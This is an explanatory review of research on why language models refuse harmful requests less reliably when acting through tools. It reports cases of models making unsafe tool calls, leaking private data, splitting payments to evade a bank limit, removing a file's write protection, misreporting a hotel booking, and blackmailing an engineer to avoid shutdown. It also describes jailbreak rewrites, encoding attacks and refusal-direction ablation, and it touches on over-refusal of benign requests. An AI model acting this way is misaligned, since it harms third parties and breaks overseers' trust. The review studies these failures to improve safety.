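# Why refusal weakens when language models act through tools and code

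## What refusal is and what changes when a model has tools

Refusal is when a language model declines a user's request because the request is harmful. Developers train chat assistants to respond to a request for help with blackmail with a short apology and perhaps a reason, while still answering harmless requests, such as one for a pancake recipe. Many of the same models now also work as agents, using software tools to search records, send messages or run code, and they refuse less reliably in that role. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) took harmful requests that five models had refused in conversation and posed matching requests with tools available. The models took an unsafe action on 10 to 52 percent of the matching requests, depending on the model. Researchers have several explanations for this refusal gap but have not yet agreed on which one matters most.

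A model's "no" counts as a refusal only if the model declines because of potential harm. Models also decline because they can't do the task, or say they can't. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a fine-tuned model claimed in 255 of 374 replies that it had no access to a tool that its prompt had just supplied. These replies are malfunctions, and counting them as refusals makes the model look more cautious than it is.

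### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Most of its refusal behavior comes after this training.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations and adjust the model's weights to make the example replies more probable. Some examples pair a harmful request with a written refusal. The set of examples can be tiny. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes one with 80 harmful requests, paired in rotation with eight short refusals, and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples in that set contains a tool definition or a tool call.

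Training on preferences usually follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the chat model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another language model compares the replies, guided by written principles. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, drops the reward model and trains on pairs of better and worse replies. To create such pairs, the recipe in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) has the model write three answers of its own to each harmful prompt, and one more under a system instruction that forces a refusal. The recipe's general examples come from the "no-tools" split of an instruction dataset.

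This training has a large effect on written answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model family, across its released training stages. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the instruction-following branch gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time before any of this training and 3.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization then raised the rate, and it was 3.9 percent in the final model, after reinforcement learning. The written examples used in supervised fine-tuning seem to account for most of the reduction in this model, though the stages differ in their data as well as their method.

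Throughout, the model is rewarded for its replies. A reward model of this kind takes in a prompt and some text and returns a number, and it has no input for what happens in a database afterwards. Developers could include tool calls in safety training, since a call is also a string of tokens, but often they didn't. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the harmlessness training environments for Claude 4, Anthropic's 2025 model family, were chats without tool calls.

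### How a tool call comes about

A model with tools still produces only tokens. Ordinary software outside the model carries out the actions, and the two run in a loop.

The software first places in the model's context a schema listing each tool's name, purpose and arguments, along with instructions on how to format a call. The user's request follows. The model then predicts the first token of its reply, which either starts a sentence or opens a structured call. If it opens a call, the model next writes a function's name and values for its arguments. The software reads this output, runs the function, and adds the result to the context. The model then writes either another call or an answer to the user. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) let this loop run for up to ten turns.

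A user might ask a school's records assistant to raise a student's grade from C to A without the teacher's approval. In a chat setting, the context holds the request and perhaps a line about the assistant's role. A safety-trained model will probably open with "I can't", and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. If the model complies instead, the user gets only text about how a person might change the grade.

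In the tool setting, the context also describes a function for changing grades, such as the change_grade function that Gupta and colleagues gave their models. Its schema might require a student number, a course, the new grade and an approval ticket, and the request supplies most of these. A model that complies fills in the fields, leaving the ticket blank or inventing a value for it, and the software changes the record unless another safeguard prevents it. The model never has to write a sentence agreeing to the request. Gupta and colleagues score such calls with fixed rules, one of which flags an authorization field that is missing, empty or filled with a value like "skip_approval".

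Their transcripts include similar cases. When asked in chat to pull a student's academic history and send it to a private email address outside the normal workflow, all five models refused, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in one short sentence. When given a tool prompt that pressed for structured output only, the same Llama model wrote that no authorization note was required and looked up a student's private record twice. Because the two requests differ, the comparison illustrates the gap between chat and tool use but doesn't measure it.

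Going from chat to tools changes several things at once, and a good experiment has to separate their effects. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) adds intermediate steps between the two settings. In one step, tool exposure, the model gets the tool schemas with an instruction to answer in conversation. Any refusal that disappears at this step disappears before anyone has told the model to act. The schemas and format instructions may introduce a call prior, a tendency to begin the reply with a tool call before the content of the request has any influence. Training data can change this tendency. In the training mix of *Small agents should know what their tools do*, about 16 percent of the examples open without a call, and a model trained on this mix became more inclined to answer without one.

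Refusal is also measured differently when a model has tools. In chat, a second language model typically reads the reply and judges whether it is a refusal. In the tool setting, Rodríguez and colleagues count a model as complying if it calls the function that would do the harm. A model that tries to comply but gets the call wrong can therefore be counted as refusing, which would make the gap in refusal between chat and tool use look smaller than it is.

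### Harmful requests and harmful means

Discussions of unsafe agents often conflate two failures. In the first, a user asks for something harmful, as in the grade request, and the agent does it. In the second, the user asks for something harmless and the agent chooses a harmful way to do it, such as quietly editing the grades when told to improve the class average.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) documents a case of harmful means in ordinary programming work. During a large refactor, a coding agent ran into a write-protected file. The policy protecting the file was in the agent's context, but the agent removed the protection and finished the edit. The audit grades this as severe because the breach was flagrant, though it judges the edit itself, a change on a feature branch, to be inconsequential. Kutasov and colleagues revisit tests involving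 graver harm, in which models from across the industry, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The refusal gap concerns only harmful requests, where the harm is in the prompt before the model starts writing, so the model has something to refuse. With harmful means, nobody has asked for harm. The agent takes a harmful action on its own, perhaps many steps into a task, so there is no bad request for training to pair with a refusal. Studies of harmful means can still help identify why refusal weakens. Kutasov and colleagues now attribute the blackmail largely to gaps in safety training, and the same gaps might weaken refusal. But this is evidence about a related failure, and fixing one may not fix the other.

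### Looking for refusal inside the model

Open-weight models allow researchers to look past the reply at the computation behind it. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, keeps a vector of several thousand numbers at each token position. This is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice: attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network known as an MLP then transforms what is there. Writing $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$,

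$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The model computes its probabilities for the first token of the reply from the final vector at the last position of the prompt, which researchers call the decision position. Whatever makes "I can't" more probable than the start of a tool call must appear at that position by the last layer.

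To find a direction that tracks refusal, they run the model on two groups of prompts, say a harmful group $H$ and a benign group $B$, average the vectors in each group, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t), \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

For any new prompt, the projection $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ gives a single number, the strength of the signal along that direction.

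Studies compute a "refusal direction" from different groups of prompts, and the choice of groups affects what the direction measures. Contrasting harmful with benign prompts gives, strictly, a harm direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered. Rodríguez and colleagues compute both kinds of direction, but for refusal they compare refused and answered requests only among the harmful ones. Gupta and colleagues compared their harmful-against-benign direction with one based on refused and answered requests, and found cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The two are close, but a weaker signal along such a direction could still mean either that the model detects less harm or that it detects the harm but responds to it less strongly.

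Three interventions test whether the signal has any effect. Suppose the projection is 12 for the grade request in chat and 5 for the same request with tools.

- Ablation removes the component along the direction, $x' = x - (\hat{r}^{\top}x)\,\hat{r}$, and brings the signal to 0. If refusals then stop, the model needed the direction in order to refuse.
- Steering adds a chosen amount, $x' = x + \alpha\hat{r}$. With $\alpha = 4$ the tool prompt goes from 5 to 9. If refusals appear, the direction is enough to produce them.
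- Patching overwrites a value in one run with the value from another. Gupta and colleagues set the signal in the tool run back to its chat level, here from 5 to 12: $x'_{\text{tool}} = x_{\text{tool}} + (\hat{r}^{\top}x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{r}^{\top}x_{\text{tool}})\,\hat{r}$. If the unsafe call disappears, the drop in the signal helped to cause it.

Without an intervention, a projection shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Interventions have a weakness too, because pushing a model hard enough along almost any direction makes it produce gibberish or refuse everything.

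### One direction, then several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), the standard starting point, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each token position after the instruction. They kept the vector, or direction, that performed best on separate validation prompts, where it had to switch refusal off when ablated and on when added, with little other change. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction lowered the refusal rates and produced unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could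 be dangerous.

In the same paper, Arditi and colleagues traced how one adversarial suffix, a string of optimized nonsense attached to a harmful request, got past refusal in the smallest model. The suffix weakened the refusal signal, and the attention heads that contribute most to that signal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This is a single case, but it lends some support to the suspicion that long tool schemas or search results could have a similar effect. Arditi and colleagues also warned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself, a caveat that later users of the method have not always repeated.

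Later work still finds that directions can control refusal, but it finds more than one of them. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed eleven directions from eleven sets of prompts that a model should decline or tends to decline, including hate speech, requests too incomplete to answer, and questions that presuppose a body. The directions were clearly distinct, with cosines mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, steering along any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Most of the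 steered models refused nearly everything at the strengths used for the main results, which makes differences between directions hard to detect, although the paper describes a similar trade-off at weaker settings. Ablating the directions showed clearer differences. With the safety direction removed, the models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of the incomplete, unanswerable and similar requests, while ablating a direction computed from all eleven sets together eliminated 70 to 87 percent of the refusals tested.

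Even refusals due to harm and refusals due to ignorance have similar directions inside a model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, matched the two kinds of refusal on topic and wording. They found cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 between the directions at the layer where they were most similar, and the differences emerged mainly in later layers. So a strong signal along a refusal direction is not enough to tell why a model is about to decline.

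The original result also doesn't carry over cleanly to newer models. When Gupta and colleagues ablated their direction in chat, refusal of harmful requests fell from 68 to 33 percent in Command-R-7B but rose from 78 to 94 percent in Qwen3-14B. Part of this may come from how each team chose its direction. Arditi and colleagues chose their vector by its effect on refusal, whereas Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where the two group averages were furthest apart. Only Command-R's direction passed the earlier paper's check that ablation barely changes the model's behavior on harmless prompts.

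### Five explanations and their predictions

We can now use these methods and terms to state what each explanation of the refusal gap claims and what should be true if it is right.

1. Safety training covered conversations only, so a model with tools is working on inputs unlike those on which it learned to refuse (a distribution shift). Safety training that includes tool definitions and calls should then close most of the gap.
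2. Later training for tool use wears down a refusal that the model had already learned. The same model should refuse less after that training than before it, perhaps in chat as well, and even if every training example was harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports losses of this sort after fine-tuning on harmless data unrelated to tools.
3. The format of a tool call skips the opening words with which refusals begin. With the request and the tools unchanged, a model that may write a sentence first should refuse more often, and a strict format that has nothing to do with tools, such as a one-letter answer, should weaken refusal too.
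4. A harmful purpose reaches the model as a series of ordinary operations, none of which looks harmful by itself. Refusal should hold where one call carries the whole harm and fail where the harm lies in the combination.
5. The task, or a long context, takes up attention that the harmful request would otherwise get. Refusal should fade as steps and retrieved material pile up, and recover when the software repeats the original request just before the model answers. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), on models that process images as well as text, calls the loss from accumulated material "context dilution" and the loss from concentration on the task "safety focus displacement".

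All five explanations could be true at once, of different models or of different requests to one model. But the grade request is short, openly harmful and needs only one call, so neither a broken-up purpose nor a long context could explain a failure on it. Models also made unsafe calls on the benchmark of Gupta and colleagues, which consists of single-step requests. Those two explanations can add to the gap in longer tasks, but some of it exists without them. Measurements from inside the model should help separate the remaining explanations. If a model's harm signal is missing when it makes the call, disguise by ordinary operations or loss of attention becomes the more likely cause. If the signal is intact, the model detects the harm but fails to decline, which could be due to gaps in safety training, later tool training or the call format.

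## Where refusals are lost between chat and tool use

In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (October 2024), Kumar, Lau and colleagues introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. The paper appeared at a conference in 2025 as *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12 percent of the harmful requests in chat and 74 percent as a browser agent. The researchers then had people rewrite the prompts to get around the agents' refusals. With these rewrites, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 tasks, and an agent running o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, attempted 63.

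The figure of 98 shows how little refusal protected against a determined user, but it doesn't measure the refusal gap, because the rewriting was itself an attack. Comparing 12 with 74 percent comes closer to measuring the gap, but the two settings still differed in several ways. For example, a chat request to write a blackmail message became a request to write one and send it to a given address.

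### Adding tools step by step

Rodríguez and colleagues, at KU Leuven, kept each request the same and changed its surroundings in steps, using AgentHarm, a public benchmark that pairs each harmful task with the functions needed to carry it out. They tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, under five conditions:

1. **Chat.** The system prompt describes a helpful assistant, and a line after the request asks for an answer in plain English.
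2. **Agent prompt.** The system prompt describes an autonomous assistant in a live environment and tells it to issue tool calls rather than only describe the steps. The model has no tools yet.
3. **Tools shown.** The context now includes schemas for seven general tools, such as sending email and running code, and for the functions that the task needs. The system prompt no longer tells the model to issue calls, and the request still asks for prose.
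4. **Tools shown, calls encouraged.** The schemas stay, and the full agent prompt returns. The system prompt now favors tool calls while the request asks for prose.
5. **Told to act.** The line after the request tells the model to carry it out by calling tools.

All the agent prompts also tell the model to use its own judgment about which requests to carry out, so refusing is always an option. The researchers wrote three versions of the final line, sampled eight replies for each, and left out requests that hint at a particular tool. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused.

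| Model | Chat | Agent prompt | Tools shown | Tools shown, calls encouraged | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
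| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |

Refusal rates fell in every model between the first condition and the last. The smallest drop was 15.5 percentage points, in Gemma-4-12B (95 percent confidence interval 8.4 to 23.3), and the largest was 84.4 points, in Llama-3.1-8B (77.5 to 90.8). The two models had almost the same refusal rate in chat but ended up 68 points apart, so a chat test would not have revealed the difference.

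Telling a model that it is an autonomous agent, and even telling it to use tools, doesn't weaken refusal much if it has no tools. The agent prompt alone lowered refusal by at most 2.4 points, and in Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B refusal rose by about 8 points.

Most of the models lost a large share of their refusals once tool schemas were added, even though the request still asked for prose. This tool exposure accounts for 35 to 88 percent of the final drop when the system prompt encourages calls, and for 23 to 62 percent when it doesn't. Under the milder prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate had already fallen 39 points at this stage. That prompt isn't neutral either, since it describes the tools as how the assistant accomplishes tasks. But the agent-prompt condition and the exposure condition with calls encouraged share the same system prompt, so comparing them comes close to isolating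 the effect of the schemas. From the first to the second, refusal fell from 96.3 to 39.5 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 94.0 to 85.0 percent in Gemma-4-12B.

Once tools are present, only harmful calls count as compliance, so the refusals lost at exposure were mostly replaced by tool calls rather than harmful essays, even though the user had just told the models to write prose. Either a call prior or training that leaves refusal weaker on any prompt containing schemas would produce this pattern, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. It does show that the gap can appear without an instruction to act, though adding one can widen it a great deal. The instruction lowered refusal by another 43.5 points in Qwen3-32B, compared with 3.5 in Llama-3.1-70B.

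One task asks the assistant to find a safe hotel in Newcastle and tell the user's clients where to meet for a drug handoff. Qwen3-32B declined to help with illegal activity when asked for prose, but in a longer run where it was asked to issue the necessary tool calls, it searched for hotels, fetched the clients' addresses and emailed three of them the meeting place. It then reported that it had booked the hotel, although it had only searched for one.

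### Following refused requests into the tool setting

Average refusal rates don't show what happens to the particular requests that a model refused in chat. Gupta and colleagues follow those requests with a measure they call conditioned divergence. Let $T_R$ be the set of harmful requests that a model refused in chat, and let $m$ be the way the tool version is phrased, either ordinary or with added pressure. Then

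$$\Delta_m = \frac{\left|\{t \in T_R : \text{the tool run of } t \text{ in mode } m \text{ makes an unsafe call}\}\right|}{|T_R|}.$$

Qwen3-14B refused 75.3 percent of 384 harmful requests in chat, or about 289. With tools and ordinary phrasing, it made an unsafe call on 51.9 percent of the requests it had refused in chat, or about 150. Its unsafe-call rate over all 384 requests was 54.4 percent, which implies about 59 unsafe calls on the roughly 95 requests it hadn't refused, or 62 percent. The model was therefore only modestly less likely to make an unsafe call on requests it had refused in chat than on those it hadn't.

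Command-R7B refused 66.7 percent of requests in chat, or 256, and made unsafe calls on 9.8 percent of the tool-use counterparts of those requests, about 25. This divergence is about a fifth of Qwen3-14B's, but much of the difference comes from how rarely Command-R7B uses tools. It called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. On benign requests it called a tool 40 percent of the time, against 83 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. The other three models fall between Command-R7B and Qwen3-14B, with divergences of 13.2 percent for Gemma-3-27B, 22.9 percent for Llama-3.1-70B and 28.7 percent for Mistral-7B.

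A low divergence doesn't establish that refusal carried over, because the matching tool runs without an unsafe call include harmless calls, requests for more details and failures to act, as well as refusals. The measure is also stricter than a refusal rate about what counts as a failure, since a run counts against the model only if one of the fixed rules flags an actual call. Those rules also flag 1.4 to 3.4 percent of benign runs, too few to account for the divergences above.

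### How much of the gap comes from counting

Even if these figures are accurate, they may not show that tools weaken refusal. AgentHarm's tasks require actions, such as moving money or posting messages, that a chat model without tools can't perform. If the model answers "I can't do that", this may be true. A judge that scores the reply as a refusal inflates the chat refusal rate, which then falls once the model has the tool, even if its response to harm hasn't changed. The wording and the scoring method also change between chat and tool use, so the drop might have little to do with safety.

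Results on benign requests strengthen this argument. In the chat condition, under the same counting rule, the eight models refused 23 to 61 percent of benign requests. Gemma-4-12B declined another 44.5 percent only because it lacked the means to carry them out, so it turned down about four in five benign requests in total.

Rodríguez and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and used pattern-matching rules to sort the chat replies by stated reason. They don't count a reply as a refusal if its only stated reason is missing tools or access. The table shows the results in percent. The column for refusals that cite harm includes those that also mention missing tools or access.

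| Model | Harmful: refused, citing harm | Harmful: refused, no reason given | Harmful: only missing means (not counted) | Benign: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0 | 65.0 | 1.0 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.6 | 43.1 | 1.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.7 | 71.4 | 1.7 | 25.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 33.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 69.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 22.8 |
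| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 61.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 37.4 |

Replies in which the model's only stated reason is that it lacks the means to comply make up at most 5.2 percent of the answers to harmful requests. The reported refusal rates already exclude them, so the simplest form of the objection fails. Refusals that give no reason are still ambiguous, and they make up most of the refusals from the two Llama models. A bare "I can't fulfill that request" could mean either that the model is unwilling or that it is unable.

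A deliberately strict test of the claim that tools weaken refusal is to discard every unexplained refusal in chat but keep all refusals in the tool setting, whatever their reason. Refusal rates for Qwen3-8B, Ministral-3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and both Gemma models still fall by 15 to 42 points, almost as much as before. Qwen3-32B's drop shrinks from 67 points to 24, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 84 to 19. Llama-3.1-70B's drop vanishes, since only 17.7 percent of its chat replies are refusals that cite harm and it refused 60.7 percent of the time with tools. But this test probably understates the drop for the Llama models. Both gave unexplained refusals to about 20 percent of benign requests and at least 65 percent of harmful ones, so most of those refusals do seem to depend on harm.

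A stricter check compares refusals of harmful and benign requests. In chat, Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful requests 62 points more often than benign ones. When told to act, it refused only 9.6 percent of harmful requests, so even if it refused no benign ones, the gap shrank by at least 52 points. The same calculation gives a minimum loss of about 25 points for Qwen3-32B and 3 to 5 points for Qwen3-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. It doesn't establish any loss for gpt-oss-20b or the Gemma models, whose smaller drops in refusal could in principle come from a general reluctance in chat that tools remove. These minimums ignore sampling error, and the actual losses are probably larger because models with tools are likely to refuse some benign requests too.

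Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B keep a drop of roughly 20 points or more on both checks. In those two models, a substantial part of the gap is very unlikely to result from chat models lacking tools. The gap may well be just as real in the other models, but its size depends on how one treats unexplained refusals and refusals of harmless tasks.

The change of scoring method matters less. A second language model re-read 40 chat replies from each tested model and agreed with the main judge on 67.5 to 95 percent of them, depending on the model. Even if every disputed reply had been wrongly counted as a refusal, refusals would still drop in all the models except Ministral-3-8B, where the judges disagreed most. Scoring in the tool setting looks for calls, so it misses harmful answers in prose as well as botched calls, and its errors mostly make the gap look smaller. It also detects replies that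 refuse in words while making the forbidden call, which Cartagena and Teixeira observed in every model they tested.

The main experiment scores only a single reply, which could still exaggerate the gap because a model might begin a task and refuse a step later. When Rodríguez and colleagues let the models run to the end, on a larger set of AgentHarm requests and with somewhat different prompts, seven of the eight ended in refusal at rates within about 7 points of their single-reply figures. Llama-3.1-8B ended in refusal 31.6 percent of the time instead of 7.5, so the 84-point figure overstates its drop over a whole task. It was also the least competent agent, meeting 46 percent of a task's criteria on average after calling a harmful function, while the other models met 69 to 89 percent.

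### The same words with and without tools

Differences in wording are harder to rule out than differences in scoring as an explanation for the gap between chat and tool use. In their benchmark, Gupta and colleagues use chat prompts that never mention tools and tool prompts that name specific ones, and they acknowledge that they can't attribute the failures to tools alone. The KU Leuven experiment keeps the request fixed, but the system prompt and the closing instruction change between the chat and action conditions.

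Yu, Carroll and Bentley, in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), keep all the wording the same and vary only whether the model has tools. The models act for a bank that forbids transfers above $1,000 and splitting a payment to get around the limit. There are five types of prompt: plain requests, requests that present the transfer as an internal adjustment, ones that need arithmetic first, ones that claim administrative authority, and ones that describe an emergency.

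Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the policy. With tools, it attempted or made forbidden transfers in 63 percent of the plain cases and 85 percent of the internal adjustments, but in only 12 percent of the emergencies. In one example, the chat model declined to transfer $2,000 because the amount exceeded the limit, not because it had no way to make the transfer. With tools, the model sent two payments of $1,000.

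Mistral 7B's results were more mixed. The paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in text, but its results show that Mistral committed violations in 18 percent of the arithmetic cases and 18 percent of the emergencies. With tools, the rate rose to 57 percent for arithmetic and stayed at 18 percent for emergencies. Mistral committed no violations on plain requests, with or without tools.

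The software also blocks forbidden transfers in half of the tool runs and allows them in the other half. Yu and colleagues report that Llama attempted violations in 82 percent of the arithmetic cases and completed them in 41 percent. They argue that counting only completed harm hides the blocked attempts, and their advice to count attempts is sound. But 41 is exactly half of 82, as one would expect if the model behaved identically in both kinds of run, so the gap between the figures could come entirely from the blocking.

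This study supports the idea that tools affect refusal even when the wording stays the same, but it has two limitations. The requests are ordinary banking tasks that conflict with a stated rule, and a model that breaks a transfer limit might still refuse to help with blackmail. Rodríguez and colleagues also point out that Yu's team had no condition in which the model sees the tools but is told to answer in conversation, so the effect of seeing a tool can't be separated from the effect of being free to use it.

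Rodríguez and colleagues ran a smaller test of a clearer harm, using 250 scenarios built from PrivacyLens, a dataset about handling private information. A fixed system prompt told the model not to share such information with unauthorized recipients, and the user then asked it to do so with a named communication tool. Only the setting and the closing instruction changed. Refusal fell from 99.6 to 0.4 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 86.4 percent to zero in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma-4-12B it fell only from 56.4 to 48.4 percent, and in gpt-oss-20b the change from 34.0 to 29.6 percent was too small to distinguish from chance.

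## Safety training that covered conversations and not actions

The idea that safety training leaves gaps comes from research on chatbots. Safety training data is far smaller and less varied than the text from which a model learns its abilities. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued that a model therefore understands some forms of request that its safety training never covered, and follows harmful requests in those forms as it would any other request. They called this mismatched generalization.

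Their clearest example uses a standard encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 3 percent of 32 harmful requests in plain English, and to 34 percent of the same requests when they were encoded. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered only 3 percent of the encoded requests, mostly because it couldn't read them, so GPT-4's greater ability made it less safe on these inputs. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety measures may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that making models larger won't achieve this by itself.

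Tool use fits the pattern. Developers train models to read tool schemas and write calls. If safety training contained only conversations, a model given the grade request and a change_grade function has learned how to make the call but has had no training examples of declining one. Wei and colleagues also noted that safety can fail to carry over to unusual output formats such as JSON, the structured text in which many models write their tool calls. Such a gap would explain why adding tool schemas removed many refusals in the experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues, even though the user still asked for prose.

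In the same experiment, however, a system prompt describing an autonomous agent in a live environment barely lowered refusal when the model had no tools, though such prompts are probably also rare in chat safety training. Unfamiliar input alone therefore can't be enough to weaken refusal, and anyone defending this explanation has to explain why tool schemas matter more than other unfamiliar input.

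OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Wei and colleagues could only infer what safety training had left out. A developer investigating its own model can check the training data directly.

### Anthropic's account of its own models

Kutasov and colleagues, working at Anthropic, wanted to know why Claude 4 sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests. They considered three possible causes:

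- Safety training might have been rewarding such behavior by accident.
- Other training, such as training for capabilities, might have generalized badly.
- Safety training might have had gaps, so that in situations it didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

The company now thinks that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. It says that alignment data consisting mostly of chats without tools had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but not for agents.

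Where safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model may fall back on how AIs behave in fiction. In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, the model behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used other names, though it still misbehaved often as Claude. The researchers suspect that the model treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as fictional AIs tend to. To change this, they trained a base model on fiction about well-behaved AIs, none of it aimed at the test scenarios, and misconduct fell. With a larger collection that also included documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

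The team also ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller model. Alignment kept improving during the run, even in a baseline version that had received none of the new documents. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that neither safety training nor other training caused the misconduct. The inference is reasonable for safety training but weaker for other training, because the run used only environments that target harmlessness and could hardly have revealed damage from training on code or tools.

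All these tests measure harmful conduct that nobody asked for, not refusal of harmful requests. Anthropic's post also reports no refusal rates for matched requests with and without tools. The post supports the claim that chat-based safety training can fail to carry over to agents, but it is only indirect evidence that this failure causes the refusal gap.

### Demonstrations, advice and unused tools

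Anthropic's researchers then tried to correct Claude Sonnet 4's behavior with additional training. Before this training, the model's misconduct rate averaged 22 percent across three scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

To supply the missing agentic examples, the researchers used Claude to generate scenarios with the same structure as the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the harmful option, and trained on them. The misconduct rate fell only to 15 percent. If the lack of agentic examples had been the whole problem, training on 10,000 that closely resembled the tests should have lowered the rate much further.

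The researchers next improved the answers by generating new transcripts with added instructions in the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to defer to humans on final decisions. They removed these instructions before training on the transcripts. The new answers contained more explicit reasoning about ethics, whereas the earlier ones had often just ignored the harmful option. Training on the new answers reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and nearly tripling the amount of data reduced it to about 1 percent.

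A third dataset consisted of ordinary conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical problem, and it contained no agentic dilemmas. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to act more widely without human approval, and Claude suggests ways to speed up the response while preserving oversight. Three million tokens of such advice, about a tenth the size of the first dataset, had roughly the same effect as the largest set of agentic scenarios. The post's introduction gives the resulting misconduct rate as zero, though a later comparison implies about 1 percent.

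The advice worked only when the answers were good. Claude had rewritten each draft answer to bring it closer to the constitution, and without this final step the misconduct rate was 19 percent, compared with the original 22 percent. The table gives the rate after each kind of training.

| Training examples | Ordinary answers | Improved answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts in scenarios like the test | 15 | 3 |
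| The model advises a user in chat | 19 | about 1 |

The researchers improved the answers differently in the two rows, and the datasets differ greatly in size, so the small differences between rows don't mean much. The differences between columns are much larger. Better answers produced most of the improvement with both agentic and conversational examples, which is hard to reconcile with the view that safety training failed only because it was in chat form.

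Training on examples that closely match a test can fix the behavior the test measures but leave much of the underlying problem in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model trained on scenarios similar to the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on scenarios resembling the tests. In the smaller experiments, the advice data produced the best results on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior.

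A separate Anthropic experiment came closer to testing tool format. The researchers started with training environments in which a user makes a harmful request in chat, usually with a short system prompt or none. They kept the request but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help. The tools were never useful for the task. When the researchers mixed these environments with the simple ones, misconduct on the agentic tests fell faster during training.

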